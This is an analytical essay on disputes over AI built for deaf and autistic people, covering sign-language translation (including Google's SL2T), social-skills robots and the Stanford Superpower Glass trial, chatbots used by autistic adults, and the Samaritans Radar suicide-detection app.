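Deaf people disagree about whether having fewer interpreters would be a loss. In *Deaf in AI*, the deaf scholar De Meulder (2025) recalls a well-educated deaf person who approached her after a talk, fed up with the logistics of interpreting, the prejudice and the loss of privacy. This person told her that AI "might finally free us from this system", but that saying so aloud "would cause a storm". She had heard the same from others in a similar position. One respondent to Atwell and colleagues' survey complained that interpreters exploit deaf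 people's need for them by charging high fees. Another refused to rely on "non human technology" for anything as important as interpretation.

That last objection is to the goal itself, though some of the reasons people give for it can be tested. Interpreters ask for clarification and respond to imbalances of power in the room. A participant in the British Deaf Association's discussions asked whether an AI interpreter could answer a question. That was a fair doubt in 2025, but conversational AI may well remove it. A preference for having a person in the room when the news is bad, however, need not change as the software improves.

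De Meulder uses the term "slippery slope rights" for measures that deaf people first reject as inadequate and that institutions later treat as normal. Her example is video remote interpreting, where the interpreter appears on a screen. Deaf patients objected to its use in hospitals because connections failed and privacy suffered, yet health care providers now consider it acceptable in some situations. Anecdotal evidence from parts of Europe suggests that services already point young deaf adults towards speech-to-text software once they use up their allotted interpreting hours.

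This fear gets stronger as the software improves, because a cheap system that works gives a government a better excuse to stop paying for interpreters. A law that let deaf people choose between the software and an interpreter would relieve most of the fear, even if the software stayed the same. Who loses when services shrink also depends on money and schooling. De Meulder points out that those who would welcome fewer interpreters tend to be highly literate and comfortable with technology, and that most deaf people have neither advantage.

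Researchers often aim to make their software as good as a human interpreter. This assumes that interpreting is the right goal, which is disputed. De Meulder has long argued that interpreting is a poor quick fix for inclusion, for example when a school places a young deaf child among hearing pupils with an interpreter and considers her included. Engineers now cite that criticism as a reason to build AI interpreters. But De Meulder's point was that the child may need classmates and teachers who sign, and that even a perfect AI interpreter would leave her just as isolated.

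The direction of translation is also disputed. The British Deaf Association calls the industry's focus on turning English into BSL a political choice, based on the idea that deaf people "need" messages from the English-speaking majority. *Direct Translation between Sign Languages* (2026) describes a model that turns one sign language into another without passing through text, so that deaf people from different countries could talk to each other. This goal may have received less attention because it would not directly benefit hearing people.

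Complaints about hearing-led research are mainly about who controls it, but that control also affects the quality of the work. According to Tang and Piper's summary, a deaf-led review of the field by Aashaka Desai, De Meulder and colleagues (2024) found unrepresentative datasets, labels without a sound basis in linguistics and flawed models. Deaf people had often taken no part in interpreting the data or checking its quality. The review also found that researchers typically describe their purpose as reducing deaf people's communication barriers, which treats deafness as the problem to solve.

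The data problem starts with broadcasters' large archives of programmes with an interpreter in the corner, which give developers signing already paired with speech. De Meulder notes that most of these interpreters are hearing people who learned to sign later in life, and that they were translating under time pressure. A model trained on their signing may struggle to translate an elderly Deaf man telling a story. Gallaudet University linguists advise developers to use data from people who sign every day, and to ask who on their own team is a deaf signer. In January 2025, a British project called SignGPT received £8.45 million to build a language model for British Sign Language. All its principal investigators were hearing, and its data included interpreted programmes.

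The British Deaf Association says it is neither for nor against AI for British Sign Language (BSL), which it thinks nobody can stop. It wants deaf signers to be "primary, non-tokenistic decision-makers" and asks where the profits will go. It suggests, among other things, that firms could pay a share of their turnover towards projects such as recording the language or teaching BSL to hearing families with deaf children. It also asks who is liable for a mistranslation, and whether models that favour common patterns will erode regional signs. Venade de Sousa (2025), in *Sign language in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, a book from the European Union of the Deaf, warns that the shift to AI could threaten the already fragile status of sign languages.

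These organisations have a stronger case here than the American association had when it opposed gene therapy, because both the signing that trains the software and the adults who would use it come from the community they represent.

### What deaf people said when researchers asked

Tran and colleagues ran their survey before any general translation system worked, so respondents were describing their hopes and fears about an imagined product. The survey offered every question in both ASL video and English, and tested whether the people taking it could sign. All but one of the 32 respondents described themselves as Deaf.

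Of the 32 respondents, 29 worried that hearing people would profit from ASL, and the same number worried that software would miss ASL grammar. Another concern, shared by 28, was that legal rights to other kinds of help would weaken. Yet 25 said they would be very willing to use automatic translation in at least one setting, and the most popular was going into a business. Opinion on medical settings was split, with most people choosing either the top or the bottom of the scale. Medical appointments were where respondents had most often wanted an interpreter and failed to get one, even though American law requires interpreting there. Patients who expect an interpreter to turn up have good reason to refuse the software, while those who don't may prefer it to pen and paper.

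Atwell and colleagues looked beyond the United States. They contacted more than 120 people and organisations in 35 countries, posted in 39 Facebook groups and offered a donation for each of the first thousand replies. In almost a year they received 42 replies, 21 from Deaf people, 12 from hard of hearing people and 9 from hearing people. All four researchers are hearing, and their questionnaire was in writing, which probably put off some signers.

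| Should developers build sign-language technology? | Yes | No | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf (21) | 13 | 1 | 7 |
| Hard of hearing (12) | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing (9) | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Overall, 69% said yes, or 64% excluding hearing respondents. Many who chose "other" wanted conditions, above all that deaf people should lead the work.

Among the Deaf respondents, 81% (17 of 21) worried about hearing people making money. Since 13 of the 21 wanted the technology built, at least nine held both views. They evidently wanted the product but distrusted the people likely to sell it, which is consistent with a dispute over control. The 81% is similar to the figure from Tran and colleagues, but the two surveys are not fully independent because Atwell and colleagues based their list of concerns on that earlier study.

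There is no sign in Atwell and colleagues' data that Deaf pride leads people to reject this technology outright, although people who see deafness as a culture might be expected to oppose it most strongly, as with gene therapy. Of the 13 respondents who called deafness purely a cultural identity, ten supported development, three chose "other" and none said no. Support was lower among the 26 who called it both a culture and a disability, of whom 16 said yes. Atwell and colleagues conclude that a cultural view may foster scepticism, and point out that everyone who called deafness purely a disability supported development, but their percentages imply that this last group contained only two people. The numbers are tiny and include hearing people, so little can be concluded about any of these groups.

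More than 80% of Deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents wanted technology that works better with sign language, while 57% of Deaf respondents chose translation between signing and spoken or written language as a benefit. A phone that accepts signing would satisfy the first wish even if its owner never used it to talk to a hearing person.

### SL2T and signing to a phone

Google released a sign language translation feature in August 2026. Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users' hands* (2026) introduced SL2T (sign-language-to-text), which translates American Sign Language into English and came first to the Pixel 11 phone. It works inside Gboard, the phone's keyboard, so a user can sign a message, a web search or a question to an AI assistant instead of typing it. It also works in Live Transcribe, an app that captions speech, where a deaf person can sign a reply. On a folding phone,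 the English appears on the outer screen for the other person to read (Yuan, *Here's how to use sign-to-text translation on Pixel 11*, 2026).

Signing to a phone to write messages or run searches largely avoids the argument about interpreters, because people don't book interpreters for those tasks. It gives signers an equivalent to the phone dictation that hearing people have had for years. The conversation feature is closer to interpreting, so the older objections apply to it.

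The software first locates points on the signer's hands, face and body. To protect privacy, it sends only the coordinates of those points to Google's servers, so the phone can discard the video at once. A translation model then turns the moving points directly into English, without first labelling each sign with a gloss. The model can't use anything that the first step fails to capture. The British Deaf Association had asked whether AI trained almost entirely on typical faces would understand the grammar of a signer with a facial difference. Google says it worked on fairness for left-handed signers, who make up about a tenth of all signers, and for people who sign with one hand while holding the phone in the other. Its announcement gives no results by dialect, race or facial difference.

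Google DeepMind trained the model on over 100,000 hours of data in more than 50 sign languages, about a quarter of it in ASL. Training on many languages together worked better than training on one. The company says it collected data with Deaf partners, but it has not said how much of the total came from them or how much shows hearing interpreters. An earlier Google dataset, *YouTube-SL-25* (2024), used captioned YouTube videos. One non-native signer chose channels that looked good, sometimes without fully understanding the signing. This method gathered data in many languages quickly, but it is quite different from what the Gallaudet linguists recommend. Google has not said whether SL2T used this dataset.

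On FLEURS-ASL, a standard test of translation from ASL into English, SL2T scored 70 on BLEURT, well above any earlier system and above the human baseline of 64.6. BLEURT uses a trained model to judge how close a translation is to the reference, so it depends less on matching words than older measures do. SL2T may still not be a better translator than people in daily life. The test starts from English sentences that Deaf interpreters put into ASL after careful preparation, and the score rewards closeness to the original English, so a person who translates the signing freely and well can lose points. Everyday users also rarely sign prepared sentences on subjects like the test's, which include the Cook Islands and federal income tax.

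Google's published sample errors are more useful than the score. In one sentence about a feathered dinosaur, the model translated "bird of prey" as "eats grey" because it misread rapid fingerspelling, which spells a word letter by letter. The model also left out the dinosaur's claws, which the signer had shown with a classifier. In another sentence, rugby games that had kicked off at 10 became games that start at 10, because the signing did not make the tense clear without context.

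Readers will suspect a mistake if a translation says "eats grey", but not if it wrongly says "Games start at 10 a.m." Only the signer could catch the second error, because she knows what she meant and can check the English before sending it, but she has to read English well to do so. Signers who read English poorly would benefit most from not having to write it, yet they are the least able to notice when a fluent sentence says the wrong thing.

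### The advisory committee and the low-stakes limit

Google involved deaf people far more than the makers of the gloves did. Sam Sepah, a Deaf employee, conceived the project, and Deaf users and experts helped test it and assess its effects. Google also set up an AI Sign Language Advisory Committee, which it says consists of subject-matter experts and many global Deaf organisations. The company and the committee wrote an impact report together on what the first version can and cannot do. In its announcement, Google does not name the committee's members or explain who chose them.

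Google says the committee lets the affected communities "directly influence our development priorities", but it mentions no power to delay or block a release. The members did have some leverage, because a joint report needs co-authors and a public refusal to sign would have embarrassed Google. Still, they had less power than the British Deaf Association asks for, which is that signers be the primary decision-makers.

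Sepah's other posts complicate the question of independence. RIT's *NTID Foundation Board* records that he chairs the WFD's AI Taskforce and sits on the board of the foundation that supports the National Technical Institute for the Deaf, an American college. Critics have asked for years that deaf people hold senior roles, and he is a deaf person who does. He also brings the WFD inside knowledge of the technology. But the WFD may have to judge Google's products, and he helped to create one of them.

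*Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool 'Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication'* (Glenn, 2026) gives the tool's main scope limit in its headline. Deaf and interpreters' associations generally count medical, educational and legal settings and live broadcasts as high-stakes, so by their definition the limit would exclude a hospital consultation or a court hearing. De Meulder describes interviews in which deaf Europeans made finer distinctions. They would accept AI for short, spontaneous exchanges with little at stake, but wanted an interpreter for long or two-way conversations with serious consequences. A chat with a shop assistant would meet most of their criteria for using AI, but a parent-teacher meeting would not, although neither person might think of it as high-stakes until a misunderstanding occurred.

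The limit fits the survey by Tran and colleagues, in which many respondents were happiest to use translation in a shop. It is much harder to enforce than a limit on a medical device, because a keyboard works in every app and every room. A receptionist at a clinic with no interpreter available can ask a deaf patient to sign to a phone. The survey found the greatest unmet need in medical settings, so people will be most tempted to ignore the limit there.

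Little is known yet about how Deaf users regard SL2T. Google reports that its testers found signing faster, more natural and more delightful than typing in English, but the company had worked with these testers. *Pixel 11's sign language translation feature looks seriously useful in real-world demo* (Keverenge, 2026), published in September, describes a video posted on Reddit in which the feature kept up with a person signing, which shows that it can work outside Google's own demonstrations. Keverenge also told readers who wondered why anyone would sign instead of typing that sign language is many Deaf people's first language. There appears to be no independent survey of users, and until recently only owners of one new phone could have responded to one.

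On 1 December Google extended the feature to some Samsung, Motorola and older Pixel phones. *Google expands Gboard's sign language interpreter* (Schenck, 2026) told readers who do not sign that their phone was now ready to be "your on-demand ASL interpreter should the occasion ever arrive". That description does not suggest that the feature is only for low-stakes use. One respondent to Atwell and colleagues had predicted that hearing people would become less willing to accommodate signers because they would wrongly think "there's an app for that".

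A company's statement of its system's limits does little to bind a hospital or council that never reads it. In *BSL Is Not for Sale*, British researchers Hickman, Hagerty and Powell (2025) examine how public bodies acquire sign-language AI and suggest rules for the buyers. According to About Access' summary of their findings, *Call for Deaf-led approach to sign language AI procurement*, British Sign Language (BSL) users more often test existing systems than help design them. The researchers recommend purchasing standards specific to BSL, independent oversight, and compulsory impact assessments led by Deaf people. Under such rules, a hospital would have to check that a system was suitable for consultations before using it in one, and Deaf assessors would have a say while the hospital could still choose an interpreter instead.

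## Robots, glasses and chatbots built to teach autistic people social skills

Signing gloves made the deaf person adapt while the hearing person only listened. Many autistic people make a similar complaint about robots, smart glasses and chatbots that teach them social skills. Autism affects how people communicate and how they experience sound, touch and other sensations. Some autistic people hold demanding jobs, while others never speak and need care all day. The makers of these systems usually want to help an autistic child get on with other people. Critics rarely object to that goal, but they question whether the child should have to behave like other people to achieve it.

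### What the systems teach and how researchers score it

A typical lesson trains a child to make eye contact, name the emotion on a face or give a reply that other people consider appropriate. Robots often use techniques from applied behaviour analysis (ABA), a therapy that teaches behaviour by rewarding it. In the phone game GuessWhat, the child acts out the facial expression that matches a cue, and the next cue appears only when a parent confirms that she got it right. A child who can make a happy face when told to would do well at this game whatever she felt. *Training and Profiling a Pediatric Facial Expression Classifier for Children* proposes letting software judge the expressions instead of a parent, which would also allow comparison with a neurotypical (roughly, non-autistic) child.

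Researchers measure progress by recording eye contact, testing whether children can name emotions, and giving parents questionnaires. These are all proxy measures. A mother may want her son to have friends, and eye contact might help him make some, but he can learn to make eye contact and still have no friends.

Robots have had mixed results even on these measures. According to a summary by Behaviorist Book Club, Zhou and colleagues (2025) pooled 13 randomised trials of virtual reality, mixed reality and robots, involving 459 children. The robots produced smaller and less consistent gains than the headsets.

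### The Stanford glasses trial

The best-known trial tested Superpower Glass, which Catalin Voss and colleagues developed at Stanford University. The child wears Google Glass, spectacles with a camera and a tiny display. Software classifies the expression of the person she is facing as one of eight emotions, including "meh" and neutral, and displays a matching emoji. Psychiatric News' *Smart Glasses May Help Children With Autism Recognize Emotions* (2019) describes two accompanying games. In one, the child guesses a parent's expression. In the other, she tries to provoke one, such as by telling a joke to get a smile. The reporter Cade Metz described a boy who had to look directly at a face before the glasses would check his answers, so the system also trained eye contact.

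Voss and colleagues built the glasses for parents to use at home because they might help a family that cannot get a therapist. HealthExec's *AI-driven wearable acts as social guide for children with autism* reports that experts recommend 20 hours of ABA a week, which costs an American family $40,000 to $60,000 a year, and that waiting lists can last 18 months.

The trial enrolled 71 children aged 6 to 12, 63 of them boys. All were already receiving ABA. The researchers randomly assigned 40 to use the glasses as well and 31 to continue ABA alone, according to Medical Xpress' *Digital intervention ups socialization in children with autism* (2019). Families in the glasses group were supposed to hold four 20-minute sessions a week for six weeks. The researchers then compared the two groups on four measures.

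| Measure | Where the score comes from | Children with glasses, compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Vineland socialisation scale | Parents' reports of everyday behaviour | 4.58 points better, statistically significant |
| Social Responsiveness Scale | A questionnaire for parents | Better, but not significantly |
| NEPSY-II | A test the child takes | Better, but not significantly |
| Emotion Guessing Game | The child names emotions that an examiner acts out | Better, but not significantly |

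Testing four measures raises the odds that at least one will look significant by chance, so the researchers required a p-value below 0.0125 on each instead of the usual 0.05. Only the Vineland result met that threshold, at 0.005. The average Vineland score is 100, and about two-thirds of children score within 15 points of it, so a gain of 4.58 points is modest. Voss and colleagues considered it comparable to the gains from standard therapy.

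The trial's weakness is that its only significant result came from ratings by parents, who knew whether their child had the glasses. In *Tech firm's 'Superpower Glass' for autism not so super, experts say* (Furfaro, 2019), neuroscientist Rebecca Jones said that seeing a child in the glasses might be enough to change how parents perceived him. Parents' hopes have less influence on the two tests that the children took themselves, and those showed no clear advantage, although recognising emotions is the skill the glasses are meant to teach.

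An earlier pilot study had looked far more impressive. Science News' *Google Glass could help children with autism socialize with others* reports that the average score on a test of 40 acted emotions rose from about 28 to 38. The pilot had no control group, so some of the rise may have come from taking the same test twice.

Other details in Furfaro's report weaken the case further. Of the 71 children, 19 dropped out before the treatment ended and another 16 before the follow-up. Those with the glasses used them for about half the recommended time, and their gain on the Vineland scale had disappeared six weeks after they stopped. The psychologist Connie Kasari doubted that the glasses addressed the right problem. Most autistic children can name an emotion, she said, but don't know what to do about it in context. *Toward Continuous Social Phenotyping* supports her, reporting that 16 autistic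 children differed only subtly in accuracy from 17 others in an experiment with an early prototype.

Little has come of the glasses since. Stanford licensed them exclusively to Cognoa, a company founded by Dennis Wall, one of the researchers. In 2019 the FDA gave the product breakthrough status, which speeds up review but is not approval. A later trial, listed in Veeva's *Investigation of Mechanisms of Action in Superpower Glass*, assigned only 20 participants to versions that emphasised either looking at faces or recognising emotions. *A Review of and Roadmap for Data Science and Machine Learning*, from 2023, says the glasses had reached the market, but a later trade-press interview, Citeline's *Floreo CEO Champions FDA Path For Autism VR Therapy*, says there was still no approved medical device for treating autism.

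### Who chose the goal

Voss told Metz that he "was trying to build software that could recognize faces" and knew that some people struggled to do so. The idea for the technology therefore came before the choice of beneficiaries. Autistic children and their parents took part in design sessions about what the interface should look like, but by then the researchers had already decided that the children should learn to read faces.

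This is a common pattern. Naba Rizvi, a computer scientist who identifies as autistic, and colleagues reviewed 142 papers on robots for autistic people, published between 2016 and 2022. They presented the results in 2024, and Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, gives a full account:

- 93.5% of the papers used the medical model of autism.
- 122 of the 142 aimed at treatment or diagnosis.
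- Nearly 90% involved no autistic people in the design.
- 17.7% did not include autistic people's views at any stage and relied on therapists, carers or special-needs teachers.
- 86% of those that gave participants' ages included no adults.

The 93.5% mostly reflects what the robots were for, because Rizvi and colleagues counted every paper on diagnosis, treatment or therapy as using the medical model. A paper about a therapy robot that autistic adults had asked for would still count. The figures on participation are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a theory of disability. But UC San Diego's *Computer Science Researchers Are Getting it Wrong* overstates them when it says that nearly 90% of researchers didn't bother to ask autistic people whether they needed the technology. Researchers could have asked that without including autistic people in the design, and some papers may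 not have mentioned informal consultation.

Including autistic people would probably have changed some designs. Rizvi notes that autistic children tend to prefer robots that don't look human, yet only 13.9% of the studies used one. In 76 studies the robot looked at least partly human, and most of these robots acted as the child's mentor. Rizvi argues that a machine teaching a child to behave more like a human implies that the child is deficient in humanity. Engineers may have made the robots look human because a robot needs a face to teach children about faces.

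Spiel, Frauenberger and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2019 about technology for autistic children. They called the children "purportedly the beneficiaries" and a secondary audience for purposes that other people had set. The glasses fit this description fairly well. In the pilot, 12 of the 14 families reported more eye contact, which *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool* presents as a success. One parent said, "A switch has been flipped; my child is looking at me," according to Stanford Medicine Children's Health's *Google Glass Helps Kids with Autism Read Facial Expressions, Stanford Study Finds*. The change obviously mattered a great deal to the parent, but the quote doesn't show whether the child enjoyed looking or found it a strain.

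### Double empathy and masking

This training is usually based on the idea that autistic people lack "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think and feel. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, rejected that explanation in *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (2012). He argued that when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, both have failed to see the other's point of view. He called this the double empathy problem because both people experience it, and he located it in their interaction rather than in either person's mind.

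Milton accepts that autistic people often lack insight into how others think, but adds that non-autistic people lack just as much insight into autistic minds. He says many autistic people understand the majority better than it understands them, because they need to to get by. A non-autistic person seldom needs to learn about autistic people unless a close relative is autistic. Autistic people may therefore experience well-meant efforts to normalise them as an "invasion" by people who want to change autistic people's behaviour for purposes autistic people do not share.

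If Milton is right, even glasses that identified every facial expression correctly would address only half of a shared problem. But an autistic person can accept his theory and still want the glasses, since her colleagues may never learn to understand her. The theory counts more heavily against making the training compulsory or treating it as the only thing worth funding.

The other main objection is that the training teaches children to mask, or hide autistic traits, for example by forcing eye contact or suppressing the repetitive movements that many autistic people find calming. Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues (2025) say in *NeuroBridge* that the pressure to adapt makes conversation inauthentic and mentally exhausting. Rizvi cites two studies by Cassidy and colleagues (2018 and 2020) to link a deficit-based view of autism with suicidal thoughts, but those studies measured masking, which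 they called camouflaging. People who masked more reported more suicidal thoughts.

Surveys like these cannot show that masking was the cause. Being bullied by colleagues for seeming odd, for example, could lead someone both to mask and to despair. Even if masking was the cause, six weeks of emotion games might not harm a child. But none of the four measures in the Stanford trial could have detected such harm, and a boy who learned to hide his discomfort and look at his mother would have scored better.

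### What the experiments found

In 2020 Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested part of Milton's theoretical claim with a version of the game of telephone. A researcher told a story to one person, who repeated it to a second, and so on along a chain of eight. Some chains were all autistic, some were all non-autistic, and the rest alternated between the two. The autistic chains preserved the details as well as the non-autistic ones. The mixed chains lost more, and partners in them reported less rapport. Psych Safety's *Autistic Peer-to-Peer Information Transfer is Highly Effective* points out that an autistic deficit in communication cannot explain this, because it would have made the all-autistic chains do worst.

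The experiment was small, with 72 participants according to the International Neuropsychological Society's *INS NYC 2024 Program* (2024). That makes nine chains of eight, or three of each kind, so one forgetful person early in a chain could have affected a third of the evidence for that group.

Crompton and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a larger and more diverse sample and found no difference in how well autistic, non-autistic and mixed groups passed on information. The University of Edinburgh's *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate* (2025) presents this as good news, since autistic people communicated differently but just as successfully. The result is good evidence against the idea that autistic people are generally poor at communicating. It also weakens the best-known experimental support for double empathy, because mixed groups no longer did worse than the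 others.

The finding about rapport held up in Edinburgh Neuroscience's *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025). Mixed pairs again got on less well, but people who knew whether their partner was autistic had better rapport than those who did not. Telling people whether their partner is autistic may therefore achieve some of the improvement in rapport that designers expect from training, though an autistic employee might reasonably worry about what else her manager would do with the information.

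Milton reviewed the wider evidence in a 2026 keynote speech, summarised in Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Double Empathy On Stage* (2026). Non-autistic people form worse first impressions of autistic people than of each other. In research on family misunderstandings, non-autistic relatives blamed the autistic person, who tended to reflect on both sides. But autistic people overestimate how favourably others see them, which suggests that some of the difficulty is theirs. A 2024 critique called the double empathy theory poorly conceptualised and short of data. Milton replied that it came from sociology, not psychology, and agreed that it needed refining. That answer is adequate if the theory is a way of thinking about conversations, but less so if designers and clinicians are supposed to act on it.

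### People who cannot join the argument

Some parents and advocates object that Milton, Rizvi and other articulate autistic adults do not speak for their children. They often use the term "profound autism", which a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* proposed in 2021 for autistic people who need round-the-clock access to a carer. Most people in this group have a severe intellectual disability or little or no language.

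These families can feel that "difference, not deficit" doesn't describe their children. A boy who cannot tell anyone that his tooth hurts would still have that problem if strangers understood autism better. Teaching him to respond to his name is hardly about social conformity, since it might stop him from walking into traffic. Parents also fear that if autistic adults persuade funders to abandon treatment research, the people who most need help will lose it without having had any say.

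The experiments on double empathy do little to answer this. Participants had to retell a story to the next person in a chain, so the results apply only to autistic people who can speak. An autistic adult who remembers being made to practise eye contact is a good source on how such lessons may affect a child like her, but a less reliable one on how they may affect a child who will never live independently.

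Milton is on both sides of this divide, because he has an adult son with high support needs. He told his audience that the term "profound autism" adds little to a description of what his son needs, that some people will always straddle such categories, and that individual assessments would be more useful. When someone asked whether he would wave a magic wand to make family life easier, he said he did not want to change his son, whose company he loves. This shows that a parent can care for such a person without accepting the medical model. But it is a father's view, and his son's own opinion is as hard to establish as that of any other child in the dispute.

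Parents and autistic adults are both speaking for someone else, so the user's own behavior is important evidence. A child who keeps pulling off the Stanford glasses, for example, has expressed a view without speaking. The low use of the glasses is also evidence. Jonathan Green, a child psychiatrist, told Furfaro that users might not have liked them, perhaps because they were uncomfortable or got in the way of natural interaction. But families can also be too busy for four sessions a week, so a researcher would have to record who ended each session and why to tell the two explanations apart.

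Some newer systems have a goal that both camps could probably accept. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) mentions a language-model system built to help minimally verbal autistic children interact with their parents. It also describes research in which language models greatly reduced the effort of using a communication device, such as a tablet that speaks for its user. These tools help people get a message across without requiring eye contact.

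### Chatbots that autistic adults choose for themselves

Some autistic adults seek out the kind of help that critics reject. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) found that autistic people use ChatGPT to get started on tasks, calm down, understand themselves, and translate between their own way of communicating and other people's. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a polite message telling a colleague that the user's part of a project was "functioning correctly given the parameters it's receiving". Another user concluded that "either ChatGPT is autistic or I am really AI" after recognising a familiar style in its answers.

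The study also points out that these users still do the daily work of adapting. Haroon and colleagues go further, arguing that most communication tools of this kind reinforce the deficit model because they help autistic people conform to the majority's norms. That may be true of the tools' overall effect on society, but it is a poor reason to tell an autistic employee to send the blunt version of her email and take the consequences.

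In a 2024 study by Jang and colleagues, autistic workers preferred a chatbot's advice about social difficulties at work, although a specialist thought the advice was poor. According to Haroon and colleagues, the workers preferred the chatbot for its convenience, neutrality and privacy.

None of those reasons is about whether the advice works, so the workers and the specialist may both have been right. A worker can use a chatbot at midnight without worrying about gossip, but its suggestions might still annoy her manager. She would face the consequences, so she ought to know about the risk. But the specialist's opinion is not a measure of results either. A specialist might mark advice down for failing to match what employers expect, when the worker wanted to keep her dignity as well as her job. Following a group of workers for several months would show whether the advice got them into trouble,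 but not how much trouble an honest reply is worth. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the quality of the advice is the part of this disagreement most likely to have changed.

Withdrawing the chatbot for the workers' own good would mean a professional deciding what autistic people need, which is what critics dislike about the robots. Calling the workers' use of the chatbot an adaptive preference would not justify withdrawing it, because they had also tried asking people. The chatbot also differs from the Stanford glasses in that an adult opens it when she wants it, asks her own question and can ignore the answer, while parents and therapists scheduled the children's sessions with the glasses. Autism Research Centre's *Smart Glasses* describes a Cambridge project that takes a similar approach to wearable technology. The project aims to support people who would like help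 during social interactions, and it consults autistic people throughout.

Some newer software also returns to the older objective. *SocialWise* (Tang, 2026) presents a prototype in which autistic users practise ordering food or joining a group with a chatbot, then receive feedback on their tone, engagement and phrasing. An adult could find this useful before a difficult meeting. If a school required it, most of the objections to the robots would apply, and requiring it would cost much less than requiring a course of therapy.

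### Coaching the other side

Milton's theory suggests training non-autistic people instead. Albert Tang is also the first author of *NeuroWise* (Tang, Mo and colleagues, 2026), a study of a product that does this. Thirty non-autistic adults chatted with "Alex", an autistic character played by a language model. Alex expects pizza every Friday, and the user has just come home with strong-smelling Thai food. Half the participants used a plain chatbot. The other half also saw explanations of what Alex might be feeling, suggestions about what to say and a bar showing Alex's stress.

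Before and after the chat, participants rated two statements on a seven-point scale. One was that most communication problems would go away if autistic people changed to match typical social rules. Average agreement with it fell by 0.63 points among those with coaching and rose by 0.30 among those without. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because each group had only 15 people. The rise suggests that practice alone may not build sympathy, and that a frustrating conversation with a simulated autistic person may leave people more inclined to blame real ones.

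NeuroBridge, built by Haroon and colleagues, teaches the same lesson through word choice. The user types a message to Julia, a character who takes language literally, and picks one of three versions to send. If the user asks whether she can open the window, she may take it as a question about her ability. The software then explains the misunderstanding and suggests a clearer version. A board of autistic advisers checked the scenarios and commented on the system throughout its development. All 12 non-autistic participants said afterwards that autism is a difference that "needs understanding by others", but the study had no control group, and participants who had just finished the lesson would have known which answer its makers wanted.

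A weakness of these studies is that they, too, measure proxies. People can agree with a statement about autistic people without treating an autistic colleague any better. A pilot in Rizvi's dissertation hints at this gap. After a half-hour course on autistic communication, all 19 participating employees of a technology firm could recall how to reduce sensory discomfort on video calls, but only 11 recognised what would stress an autistic colleague in an unfamiliar situation. An autism inclusion group had recruited them, so they were probably more sympathetic than most.

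The autistic people meant to benefit are also missing from the tests. In Tang, Mo and colleagues' study, a language model both played Alex and judged how each message affected Alex's stress. They say that involving autistic collaborators will be critical in future work. Most NeuroBridge participants thought Julia was an accurate portrayal of autism, which worried Haroon and colleagues because it suggests that users would accept an inaccurate portrayal just as readily. An experiment could instead pair coached and uncoached people with real autistic partners, who would not know who had been coached, and ask those partners how the conversation went.

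## Suicide-risk detection that the people watched did not want

An autistic adult can turn down social coaching without endangering her life. Software that looks for signs of suicidal thinking aims to prevent deaths, so its makers have a stronger reason to carry on when the people they want to help object. Even so, such objections stopped a British project in 2014 after nine days.

### Samaritans Radar

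Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity, launched a free app called Radar on 29 October 2014. Anyone on Twitter could sign up. The app then scanned the public tweets of everyone the subscriber followed for phrases such as "hate myself", "help me" and "need someone to talk to", according to the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*. When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and offered guidance on how to help. In its launch statement, Samaritans (2014) presented the alerts as a second chance for subscribers to see a worrying tweet they had missed.

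Subscribers used the app, but it was meant to help the people they followed. Within days, 3,000 people had signed up and the app was monitoring more than 1.6 million accounts, Digiday (2014) reported. The charity neither notified the people it monitored nor asked for their consent. They could opt out by sending it a direct message, according to ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash*, but only if they had heard of the app.

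Many of the most serious objections came from people with experience of mental illness, who used Twitter to support one another, often in the same words that triggered an alert. As Samaritans now acknowledges, they feared that people would censor their own tweets and that Twitter would become a less safe place to look for support. A petition warned that stalkers and bullies could use the alerts to find out when a target was most vulnerable. Civil Society's *Data from controversial Samaritans app to be deleted* says the petition drew more than 1,200 signatures. The charity had assumed that a Twitter user's followers were her friends.

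The critics and the charity could both want fewer suicides. Their dispute was largely about control, since an app that let each person choose who received alerts about her might have satisfied many of the critics. More accurate software would have answered some complaints, such as the one about false alarms, but it would have increased the danger from stalkers by giving them more reliable information. People would also still have objected to being watched without their agreement, even if the detector made no mistakes.

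Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, apologised a week later and closed it permanently on 10 March 2015. The charity had argued that it was not legally responsible for the data, and that if it was, an exemption for protecting people's vital interests would probably apply.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, disagreed about who was responsible in a letter dated 19 December 2014, reproduced in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015). Samaritans had decided what the app did, and had stored flagged tweets with a count of flags for each person. The charity had said on its website that "all the data is public, so user privacy is not an issue". The regulator replied that organisations must still handle public information fairly, and that people would see a tweet differently when it arrived in an email from Samaritans. It concluded that Radar had risked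 causing distress and was unlikely to comply with the law.

The letter mentions no complaint that anyone had suffered damage, so the worst fears about Radar remained untested. It also does not discuss vital interests, which leaves open whether saving lives could justify a more accurate app that watched people without their consent.

### Why most alerts would be wrong

The regulator's letter cited media reports that only 4% of Radar's alerts were genuine. A low figure is normal when software looks for something rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detector monitors 100,000 people, of whom 1 in 1,000 is at risk of suicide. It flags 90% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and does not flag 95% of everyone else (its specificity).

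- Of the 100 people at risk, it flags 90 and misses 10.
- Of the 99,900 people not at risk, it wrongly flags 5%, or 4,995.
- It therefore sends 5,085 alerts, of which 90 (1.8%) are correct.

For half its alerts to be right, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people who are not at risk. Watching a higher-risk group would help more. If 1 in 10 of the people watched were at risk, about two-thirds of the detector's alerts would be right without any changes to it.

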